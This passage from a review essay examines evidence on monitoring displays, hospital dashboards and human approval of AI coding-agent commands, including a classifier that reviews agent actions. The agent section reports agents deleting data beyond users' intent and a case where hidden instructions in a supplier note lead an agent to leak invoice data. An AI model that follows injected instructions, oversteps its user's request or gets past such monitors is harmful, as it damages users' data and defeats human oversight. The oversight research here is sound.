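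The results from a nuclear simulator were more mixed. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested six licensed crews from a plant identical to the simulated one. Each crew worked through six scenarios with three kinds of display: a computer version of the plant's old wall panels, an improved version with some added graphs, and an ecological display of the turbine side of the plant. Written procedures covered the faults in only three of the scenarios. Experts had defined the ideal response in advance, and one of them scored the operators as they worked.

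After adjustment for workload, the ecological display had a clear advantage only on faults that procedures did not cover, and only before the first alarm sounded. The displays differed little on faults covered by procedures. The ecological display also did not help much after the alarm, although the theory predicted that it would still help people solve unfamiliar problems.

These displays are meant to help operators detect unforeseen faults early, so this one gain matters. But it comes from six turbine operators, and the displays did not differ reliably when the researchers averaged over all conditions. The operators also had only about seven hours of training in the experiment, compared with years of experience with their own plant's panels. A longer trial might show larger benefits, or show that this one was due to chance.

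### A picture of the patient

Visual Patient is a medical monitor that replaces numbers and waveforms with an animated figure. The figure's body pulses with the patient's heartbeat, its lungs move with each breath, and its skin turns bluish if the blood has too little oxygen. In *Using an animated patient avatar to improve perception of vital sign information by anaesthesia professionals* (Tscholl, Handschin and colleagues, 2018), staff who saw a monitor for three or ten seconds recalled more vital signs correctly with the figure than with a conventional display. Bergauer and colleagues (2023) found a similar advantage among intensive-care staff in a computer-based test at several hospitals.

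Clinicians who recall more after a glance may not treat the patient sooner. In *Avatar-based patient monitoring in critical anaesthesia events*, Roche, Said and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned monitors to 52 anaesthesia teams handling ten-minute simulated emergencies. Teams with only the avatar figure were more likely to name the correct cause of the emergency (hazard ratio 1.78, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.13 to 2.81; a ratio above 1 means the event tends to happen sooner).

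However, the teams were not reliably faster at the critical tasks. The hazard ratio was 0.98 with the figure alone and 1.13 with both kinds of monitor side by side, and both confidence intervals included 1. Inventors of the display took part in all three studies, so trials by independent teams would be useful. For now, the evidence favours adding the figure to a conventional monitor over replacing the monitor with it. Staff also need exact values for some decisions, such as how much of a drug to give.

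### Keeping one's bearings across screens

DURESS fits on one screen, but a real plant needs many. An operator who opens a new screen has to work out which part of the plant it covers and how it relates to the previous one, and remember any reading no longer visible. David Woods used "visual momentum", a term from film editing, to describe how easily a person can carry their understanding from one view to the next. Designers can increase it by keeping an overview in sight, repeating landmarks, or letting neighbouring views overlap. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that ecological interface design does not address this problem.

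*Putting It All Together* (Burns, 2000) used a simulated fossil-fuel power station to test how closely a display should integrate related information. People detected faults fastest with the least integrated display, but they diagnosed faults fastest and most accurately with the most integrated one, even though it contained no more data than the others.

Detecting a fault may require only one abnormal reading, which is easier to spot when shown alone, whereas diagnosing the fault requires comparing several readings. A control room could reasonably have some displays that show readings separately and others that show them together. Lau and colleagues point out that Burns's participants were university students, so professional operators who know their screens well might have less trouble moving between them.

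### Showing what the automation is doing

Overseers need to see what the automation is doing as well as the process it controls, but an airliner's autopilot shows its current mode only as a short label. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight data much more than at the mode labels. They often failed to check a mode they had selected or to notice when the automation changed modes by itself. Sometimes they read a label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour.

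Hutchins designed a display to make these consequences easier to see. He first gave pilots many sets of three mode names and asked which two in each set were most alike. Their answers suggested that pilots distinguish modes mainly by whether the crew or the flight computer sets the target, and by whether the aircraft raises and lowers its nose to hold a speed or to follow a path.

One cockpit display has a scale for speed and another for altitude. A mode's icon appears between the scales if the flight computer sets the target, and outside them if the crew does. An icon near the speed scale means the aircraft is pitching to hold a speed, and one near the altitude scale means it is following a path. The icon's colour shows whether the mode is engaged or only ready to engage. Pilots can therefore see from an icon's position what they would otherwise have to work out from an abbreviation.

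The project page *Distributed Cognition in Aviation* adds that the display included a side view of the flight path, which helps pilots see where the aircraft is going next. Hutchins's team compared the design with the 747-400's interface in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center, but the page does not report which did better. The design therefore illustrates the principle well but is not evidence that it works. Because the display groups the modes the way pilots do, it could also reinforce any misunderstanding they have of the automation.

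More than a decade after Vicente and Rasmussen proposed ecological displays, *Supporting System-Centered View of Operators Through Ecological Interface Design* (2003) noted only limited evidence that such displays help people work with automation.

### Uncertain and out-of-date information

A sharp line on a screen looks equally certain whether the measurement behind it is good or poor. In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of displaying uncertainty on 59 drivers in a simulated self-driving car. As snow made driving harder, some drivers saw a continuous indication of the car's confidence in its ability to drive. They took control faster when they needed to than the other drivers did, and they trusted the car less.

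Drivers who had the display also spent more time looking away from the road. This may have been sensible, since the display indicated when the car needed more attention, but it left them relying on the car to detect its own limits. In the Uber crash, a display of the software's uncertainty might have warned the driver seconds earlier. If the software had been wrong but had reported high confidence, the display would have encouraged her to look away.

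Old data can mislead people in a similar way. Many pilots of small aircraft use weather radar images that a ground service combines from several stations and sends to the cockpit. In a 2012 safety alert, the NTSB warned that the weather in these images can be 15 to 20 minutes older than the age on the screen. The display counts from when the service assembled the image, not from when the radar scanned the storm. A pilot who steers for a gap shown between storms may find that it has closed. The NTSB linked the problem to two fatal accidents.

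A display has to show when the sensor took each measurement, so that the person watching can tell how old the value is. It should also make old values look different from new ones, because a number that has stopped updating otherwise looks the same as a steady one.

### Sensors, designers and the cost of analysis

Ecological displays combine many readings, so one bad sensor can distort several graphics at once. Suppose the DURESS reservoir has no leak but its level sensor drifts slowly downwards. The mass graphic would look the same as it does with a leak, and so would the energy graphic, because the software calculates stored energy from the level and the temperature. The operator would know that something was wrong but would need a separate check, such as looking into the reservoir, to find out what.

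A plant with too few sensors has a worse problem. If it has no outflow meter, the software can estimate the outflow from the inflow and the change in level. The balance will then always appear to hold, because the software used it to calculate the missing number, and a leak will look like ordinary demand. Reising and Sanderson tested this with a simulated pasteurising plant in *Minimal Instrumentation May Compromise Failure Diagnosis with an Ecological Interface* (2004). People diagnosed failures best with an ecological display and a full set of sensors, but having fewer sensors put that advantage at risk. An ecological display may therefore require new instruments as well as new software.

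The analysis also takes a lot of work, because designers have to identify the important relationships at every level before they can draw anything. The nuclear displays that Lau and colleagues tested covered only the turbine side, and operators used the traditional displays for the rest. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed more than two decades of ecological displays and found that designers vary in how they apply the method, so how well one display performs is only partly evidence about the method itself.

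Even a thorough analysis can leave something out. Vicente and Rasmussen concede this with their shoelace example, where the designer had not thought to display the lace's tension, which would help a person discover that the lace had snapped. "You have to trust the designer," they write. They expect the laws of physics to limit the harm from such omissions, because mass and energy are conserved whatever goes wrong. Software such as an AI agent has no equivalent law, so its designers would have to find and display other relationships that hold when the agent is working properly and break when it is not.

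## Do dashboards improve decisions and outcomes?

People in simulator experiments usually have a fault to find and few ways to find it besides the dashboard. Hospital staff have many other sources of information, so a dashboard helps patients only if someone looks at it and can act on what they learn.

Dashboards also differ in how quickly their users have to act. A monitoring dashboard shows a process's current state to someone who may have to respond within minutes, such as a nurse watching vital signs. A review dashboard summarises activity over past weeks or months, for example by comparing a doctor's antibiotic prescribing with that of colleagues. A doctor can get the full benefit of a review dashboard by checking it once a month, but a monitoring dashboard is useless during any hour when nobody looks at it. Most of the randomised trials concern review dashboards.

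### What the reviews found

*Clinical and economic impact of digital dashboards on hospital inpatient care* (Coiera, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers 70 studies. Only six were randomised trials, and 61 were quasi-experiments, mostly comparisons of a hospital before and after it introduced a dashboard. The table counts results rather than studies because some studies reported several results for one outcome.

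| Outcome | Results | Better | No clear change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Length of stay | 43 | 28 | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to patients | 21 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| Costs | 34 | 29 | 4 | 1 |
| Satisfaction of patients and carers | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Dashboards appear to reduce costs and length of stay, but this kind of count gives a weak study as much weight as a strong one. For 16 of the 29 cost reductions, the researchers reported no statistical test. Coiera's team checked 55 of the studies for bias and gave none the best rating. The results for deaths are hard to interpret because several of the studies were too small to detect a change.

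The 70 studies also cover very different dashboards. Some showed surgeons the cost of their operations and others showed intensive care staff their patients' condition, so the totals cannot show how well monitoring dashboards work. *Centralized Multipatient Dashboards' Impact on Intensive Care Unit Clinician Performance and Satisfaction* is a narrower review of shared screens that cover several intensive care patients. It found five studies, one of them randomised, and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

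### A shared screen on the ward round

*Integration of an Intensive Care Unit Visualization Dashboard (i-Dashboard)* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the randomised trial, which tested a dashboard for ward rounds in two surgical intensive care units in Taiwan. On these rounds, doctors, nurses, a pharmacist and other staff discuss each patient. Normally a nurse practitioner collected the patient's data from about 20 windows and panels and read it out to the team. The dashboard gathered the data and showed it to everyone on a 55-inch touch screen during the round. One unit used the dashboard while the other used the ordinary records, and they swapped every two weeks.

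With the dashboard, the median time to collect a patient's data fell from 10.4 to 4.6 minutes. The researchers also compared what the nurse practitioners said with the patients' records, counting results that nobody mentioned as misreported. Without the dashboard, the nurse practitioners misreported 163 of 505 abnormal laboratory results (32 per cent), compared with 1 of 577 with it. Of those 163 results, 155 were not mentioned and eight (1.6 per cent of the 505) had other errors, such as an outdated or wrong value.

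The team also adopted more suggestions from its pharmacists, dietitians and respiratory therapists. It adopted three such suggestions in 19 per cent of discussions with the dashboard and 4 per cent of those without it. One likely reason is that everyone could check a spoken number against the screen, as two pilots can check a spoken speed against the card.

Lai's team did not measure whether patients recovered better, and only 25 patients took part. The dashboard's designers helped run the study and assess its results. The team tested the reorganised data and the large screen together, so a hospital that bought only the software might see less benefit.

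### Dashboards that find patients who need better treatment

Many people with heart failure do not receive all the recommended drugs at full dose. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has a dashboard that lists its heart failure patients and their prescriptions. *DASH-HF Study* (Verma, Fonarow and colleagues, 2023) used it to find 300 veterans in the Los Angeles area whose treatment scored no more than 5 out of 10. For a random half, clinicians reviewed the dashboard and the patient's record, then telephoned the patient if they saw a way to improve the treatment. The other half received usual care.

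Six months after these clinics ended, the average treatment score was 2.9 in the dashboard group and 2.6 in the other group. The adjusted difference of 0.3 had a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.1 to 0.7, so there may have been no effect. The dashboard group had more hospital admissions (29 versus 17) and fewer deaths, but chance could explain both differences.

The clinicians were supposed to talk to the 150 patients the dashboard had identified, who seemed to need better treatment, but they reached only 60 by telephone. Those 60 ended with an average score of 3.2. The calls may have helped, but patients who answer the telephone may also be easier to treat.

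A similar approach did better with transplant patients. *Transplant Trial Watch* describes a trial that randomised ten VA transplant centres, with 1,982 patients. At some centres, pharmacists used a dashboard that flagged missed medicines, drug interactions and abnormal test results. Hospital admissions fell by 12.3 per cent and emergency visits by 11.3 per cent, but recorded episodes of acute organ rejection increased. With only ten centres, the groups may have differed from the start. The trial also compared ordinary care with the dashboard and pharmacists combined, so the pharmacists might have achieved much of the benefit with a simpler list.

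### Showing doctors their own record

Other review dashboards show clinicians how they have performed and leave them to decide what to change. *Effectiveness of clinical dashboards as audit and feedback or clinical decision support* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 11 randomised trials, mostly of dashboards like these. The results were mixed, even among trials that shared the goal of reducing antibiotic prescriptions.

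In the largest trial of doctors, Hemkens and colleagues randomly divided 2,900 Swiss primary care physicians into two groups. Every three months, one group received a one-page chart comparing their antibiotic prescribing with that of their peers. In the second year, these doctors prescribed 1.7 per cent less than the others (confidence interval from 5.1 per cent less to 1.7 per cent more). In Scotland, by contrast, dentists who saw a graph of their own monthly prescribing prescribed 5.7 per cent fewer antibiotics than those who did not.

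Xie and colleagues suggest that the Swiss doctors had little room to improve because Switzerland already had the lowest antibiotic prescribing in Europe. Another possible explanation is that the Scottish dashboard included instructions on what dentists should do differently. The trials differed in too many ways to test either explanation.

Comparing doctors with their peers may help, but the evidence is thin. In a trial with 96 American doctors, a dashboard alone raised the share of eligible heart patients who were prescribed statins by 4.1 percentage points (confidence interval −0.8 to 13.1), which chance could explain. A dashboard with peer comparison raised it by 5.8 points (0.9 to 13.5), which chance would not easily explain. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so the trial does not show that adding peer comparison improved prescribing.

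Two smaller studies found no benefit. In *Effects of a computerized feedback intervention on safety performance by junior doctors*, a feedback dashboard for 88 junior doctors had no detectable effect on their prescribing or their response to laboratory alarms. *Development of the Illinois Surgical Quality Improvement Collaborative (ISQIC)* reports a randomised trial in which adding dashboards for individual surgeons brought no further benefit to hospitals already working to prevent surgical infections.

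### Hospital command centres

A hospital command centre, an idea taken from NASA's mission control, is a room where staff watch beds, emergency queues and transfers across the hospital and coordinate where patients go. Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore reported that after it opened one, emergency patients got a bed 3.5 hours sooner and transfers from other hospitals improved by 46 per cent. *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems* finds "strong support" for such centres in a handful of studies, but calls the literature sparse.

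Simple before-and-after comparisons can be misleading, as the case of a hospital command centre in Bradford, England, shows. *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) studied the centre's displays, which update every three minutes, by comparing Bradford Royal Infirmary with nearby hospitals in Calderdale and Huddersfield that had no command centre. Bradford had already begun a programme to improve patient flow in July 2018, before it installed the displays from May 2019 and activated the centre that December.

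| Average weekly share of emergency admissions | First half of 2018 | Patient-flow programme | Displays installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died, Bradford | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Died, comparison hospitals | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Readmitted within 72 hours, Bradford | 8.2% | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| Readmitted within 72 hours, comparison hospitals | 2.5% | 2.9% | 5.6% |

Deaths at Bradford fell by a third between the period before the 2018 changes and the period after the displays arrived. Most of that fall came before the displays, and deaths also fell at the comparison hospitals. Readmissions improved at Bradford relative to those hospitals, but Bradford's own rate had already fallen before the displays arrived and barely changed afterwards. Nearly all of the later relative improvement occurred because readmissions almost doubled at the comparison hospitals.

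When Mebrahtu and colleagues analysed the technology separately from the wider programme, they found no significant effect on deaths, readmissions or infections after surgery. Covid-19 reached Britain soon after the centre opened, which makes the centre's later effects hard to isolate. The study therefore cannot rule out a benefit, but it gives hospitals little reason to expect one from the screens alone.

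### Other changes, opinions and falling use

Hospitals often change their staffing or procedures when they introduce a dashboard. In one study that Coiera and colleagues reviewed, deaths fell after a hospital introduced new information technology and gave its intensive care patients 24-hour cover from remote specialists. Another hospital saved $7 million a year with a financial dashboard and a wider campaign to stop hiring expensive contract nurses. Managers might reasonably make all the same changes, but they cannot tell how much the dashboard contributed.

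Many studies rely on users' opinions instead of results. In a survey on a VA dialysis dashboard, about 65 per cent of users found it easy to use and nearly half thought it improved care, according to *Development, implementation and user experience of the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) dialysis*. Such ratings can reveal a confusing design, but they are poor evidence of better care, as with the children's sepsis alerts.

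Use can also fall once a dashboard is no longer new. *Understanding the utilisation of a novel interactive electronic medication safety dashboard* followed staff in general practices who used a dashboard to find patients at risk from hazardous prescriptions. They used it a median of 12 times a month in the first three months and 5.5 times a month afterwards. Pharmacists said they had first worked through the patients already at risk, then returned only to look for new ones. Falling use of this review dashboard was therefore partly a sign of success, but it would be worrying for a monitoring dashboard, because new faults keep occurring.

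Researchers can also make a dashboard look better by emphasising a favourable measure. In *Primary results of the VICTORION-NOVEL*, Vaduganathan, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested a cholesterol dashboard combined with discussion calls between clinicians. The main measure was the share of patients who reached a cholesterol target, lowered their cholesterol by at least a fifth or received stronger treatment. After a year, this share was 44.2 per cent at the three dashboard sites and 48.2 per cent at the three other sites, a difference that chance could explain.

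In their conclusion, the researchers instead emphasise that more patients at the dashboard sites reached the cholesterol target (22.5 against 16.2 per cent). They also suggest that the benefit took time to appear, but they chose the cut-off dates for that analysis after seeing the data, and they had not assigned the sites at random. A delayed benefit is plausible, and a new trial with cut-off dates fixed in advance could test for it.

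### What a dashboard leaves out

A bed dashboard shows how many beds are free, but a free bed may have no nurse available, or it may be on a ward whose staff usually treat other conditions. *Designing Governance Boundaries for Hospital Bed Management* points out that such a mismatch between patients and staff is much harder to see than the number of beds. A manager who watches only that number could fill every bed and think the problem was solved.

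Dashboards can also show care as missing when only the record is missing. In one children's intensive care unit, the software displayed a safety check as not done whenever staff had not recorded it. Errors in classifying patients can be just as misleading. The VA's heart failure dashboard was at first only 54.1 per cent accurate in identifying one major type of the disease, according to *Development and Optimization of the Veterans Affairs' National Heart Failure Dashboard*. Its developers later raised this to 89.2 per cent.

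Adding measures to a dashboard can fill some gaps but makes each measure harder to find. In *An analysis of the structure and content of dashboards*, Kuznetsova, Frits and colleagues (2021) examined patient safety dashboards from ten hospitals and found 7 to 84 measures on each, with an average of 28.

A measure also becomes less informative when people try to improve the number itself. For example, a hospital can shorten the average stay by treating patients faster or by sending them home too early. Displaying readmissions beside length of stay would help managers tell which is happening.

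Another children's intensive care unit used coloured lights to show whether staff were following the steps that prevent infections from intravenous lines. The share of days on which staff recorded whether a patient still needed the line rose from 30 to 73 per cent, while records of the steps for inserting lines fell from 67 to 62 per cent. Staff can turn a light green by completing the record without changing the care. However, the infection rate fell from 2.6 to 0.7 per 1,000 days of line use, which suggests that care did improve, although the study had no comparison group.

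### What a convincing trial would compare

A trial can measure a dashboard's effect only if both groups have the same staffing, training and procedures and only one gets the dashboard. Du and colleagues came close to this in a trial that Xie's team reviewed. All 45 clinicians at an American telemedicine practice received education about antibiotics, and about half also received a dashboard showing their own prescribing. The dashboard group reduced its antibiotic prescribing more than the other group did for colds and bronchitis, but not reliably for sinus infections or sore throats.

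To test a monitoring dashboard, researchers could randomly assign hospital wards to use it or to see the same data on their existing screens. They would record how often staff looked at the dashboard, how soon they treated patients who were getting worse, and what happened to those patients. Researchers could then tell whether a dashboard failed because staff never looked at it or because they acted sooner but the treatment did not help. The trial should last long enough for the novelty to wear off. People who did not design the dashboard should measure the results, using records that staff cannot improve just by changing a status indicator.

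Few hospitals could run such a trial alone if the main outcome was death. If a dashboard reduced the share of patients who die from 3 per cent to 2.7 per cent, a trial would need about 48,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomised wards instead of patients. Companies that run software services or supervise vehicles remotely may find such trials easier, because they can assign dashboards to control desks at random and count faults that occur far more often than deaths.

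## Do people catch dangerous actions when an AI agent asks for permission?

An AI agent that writes software often interrupts its users, whereas people using a dashboard decide when to look at it. The agent runs commands, which are lines of text that tell a computer to do something, such as test a program or delete a folder. Before running a command that could do damage, the agent can show a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve that one action.

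### What the prompt shows

The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes an example of a permission prompt. It shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself ("npm test") and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The person can answer yes, no, or yes with an instruction not to ask again about similar commands. That last answer usually creates a standing rule for the whole project, so one click can approve many later requests. Most commands that only read files run without a prompt.

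A person can read a command without learning what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the file setup.py contains, so the user can only judge it by opening the file. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the permission prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both).

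### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, did coding work with the agent in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

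The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind its "auto mode", in which a second AI model, instead of a person, reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, in which people examine requests less closely after answering many. However, Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it did not, some of the fall may have occurred because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

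### What the person adds

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table is derived from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. That is about 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

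People were also less likely to block the commands that the classifier missed, where their review mattered most. They blocked 5.2 per cent of these (6 of 116), compared with 14.6 per cent of the commands it caught, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Apparently, commands that got past the classifier tended to look acceptable to people too. Hutchins's rule about independent sources would predict roughly this result, since people and the classifier were judging the same line of text.

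If the classifier only advised and a person made the final decision, that person could do harm. Suppose the classifier flagged the 937 commands. If people approved them as freely as the testers did, they would stop only 137 of them. People would probably take more care, though, because the prompts would be rarer and more often justified.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or deny all 18 actions. For another group, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that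 went too far.

People who judged every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach, and those who saw only the referred actions blocked 53.9 per cent. The model had flagged all of these actions, and people then approved nearly half of them. Some of those approvals were reasonable. For example, most people in both groups let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested call that few users would mind. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake.

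Yan's remaining group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were prompted about. The group blocked only about 40 per cent of all overreach. Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment, but excluding them gave a similar result. All the groups reported a high sense of control, including the one that blocked least.

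### How far to trust the 13.6 per cent

With 1,053 testers, chance could move Anthropic's figure by only about two percentage points either way, but the artificial setting matters much more. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a tester who noticed the dangerous command might have approved it anyway. They also lacked the main advantage developers have over a classifier, which is knowledge of their own systems. For example, a developer may know that customers are using a particular database even when nothing in the command shows it. The 6 extra catches could therefore understate what people add at work. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

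Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment cannot show whether a few careful people catch most dangers or everybody catches a few. Choosing reviewers carefully would help an employer only in the first case.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it wants customers to use auto mode. The classifier's hit rate means little without its false-alarm rate. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier then in use wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. If the later version is similar, its high hit rate did not come from blocking almost everything.

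Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and a model graded how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

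These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Comparing only flagged sessions can also make equally safe modes look different. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 auto-mode sessions and 381 manual ones, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions will be 2.4 per cent in auto mode and 6.3 per cent in manual mode. To rule this out, one would need to know how often the systems flag sessions in each mode.

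### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many users are clicking by reflex, but the approval rate alone is not enough to show this. If 1 request in 100 is dangerous, a reviewer who never makes a mistake will approve 99 per cent. A reviewer who rejects 3 per cent at random will approve 97 per cent, including nearly all the dangerous requests. The experiment is better evidence of carelessness because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

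Users' settings show more directly that people want fewer prompts. In Anthropic's data, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off the prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. One developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that careful approval defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

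People also change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to be replacing advance approval with interruption, which may come too late to stop a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second. The figures may partly reflect who keeps using the product, since people who dislike handing over control may stop before their 750th session.

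Developers' own accounts suggest more care than the experiment found. Of the 107 people who answered questions about permission prompts in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, and 76.6 per cent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular AI users, who described lapses such as approving commands without examining them. Some noticed a lapse only when something visibly went wrong.

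Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily review an agent's commands carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A command can leak a password or delete data without leaving a trace in the code, so reviewing the code later would not reveal it.

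Developers who knew about the risks did not review actions more closely either. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, since heavier use could have led people both to hear of more problems and to approve more. All the data are self-reported, and the sample was not representative of developers in general.

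### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also write a plan and ask the user to approve it before changing any code. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of requests for individual actions.

A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the work in terms that the user can compare with the original request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and previews of file changes among the most informative things an agent can show, and a single raw command line, which is what most permission prompts contain, among the least. A plan also usually arrives before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the task, whereas a request to approve a command may interrupt the user while they are doing something else.

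But rejecting a plan is often just a way of editing it. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a user who wants any change can pick "No, keep planning" and say what to alter. People who ask for a plan have probably decided to read it, so the 39 per cent shows that users engage with plans, not that they find danger in them. Similarly, in Wu's survey, 65 per cent of developers who stepped in while an agent was working said they did so because it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command.

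A sensible plan can still lead to a harmful command. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code. The agent tried to delete the shared copies on a remote server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Approving a plan that said "clean up old branches" would not have established which copies the agent could delete, so a person or software still has to check the command.

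Designers can also put checks at intermediate points in a long task. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that these checks reduced the time to finish by 13.5 per cent and that 81 per cent of participants preferred them. These results are about speed and preference, and people may not catch more dangerous actions at the checks they prefer.

### Giving the reviewer more to go on

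Sometimes even a careful reader cannot judge an action from the permission prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user has to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

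They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
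| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the relevant steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Reorganising it may have helped further. The adjusted difference between the last two prompts was an improvement of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration.

Even with the plainest prompt, these volunteers blocked 45 per cent of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks differed too much for an exact comparison, but it probably helped the volunteers that unsafe requests were common and that they had nothing to do except review. People seem to catch far more when checking is their only job, as they did with the gauges in Parasuraman's simulator.

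Someone who answered 100 permission prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes on them with the short description and 55 minutes with the most detailed version. Few people would keep spending that long on routine commands. Hossain's participants made only 12 decisions each, too few to show what happens after weeks of use.

### Leaving routine approvals to software

Current versions of Claude Code start most new interactive sessions in auto mode, so the classifier now makes many of the approval decisions that users used to make. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. A user who is asked for permission, by contrast, sees the agent's reassuring description above the command.

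False alarms also do less harm here than in a control room. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job, so nobody has to investigate the alarm. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

The classifier still lets some dangerous actions through. The earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, though with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment got past it.

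Users may also find it hard to tell what an automated reviewer is doing. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents from two companies and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated review they could barely inspect or control.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Production infrastructure is the live systems that an organisation or its customers depend on. This advice is compatible with the poor result in its experiment, because investigating one database change with enough time is different from answering the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon. Users can write rules that make the agent ask permission for chosen commands even in auto mode. A team could therefore keep prompts for the few commands that might destroy live data, show the reviewer what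 each one would affect, and let the classifier handle the rest.

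## Can people check an AI agent's work from the record it leaves?

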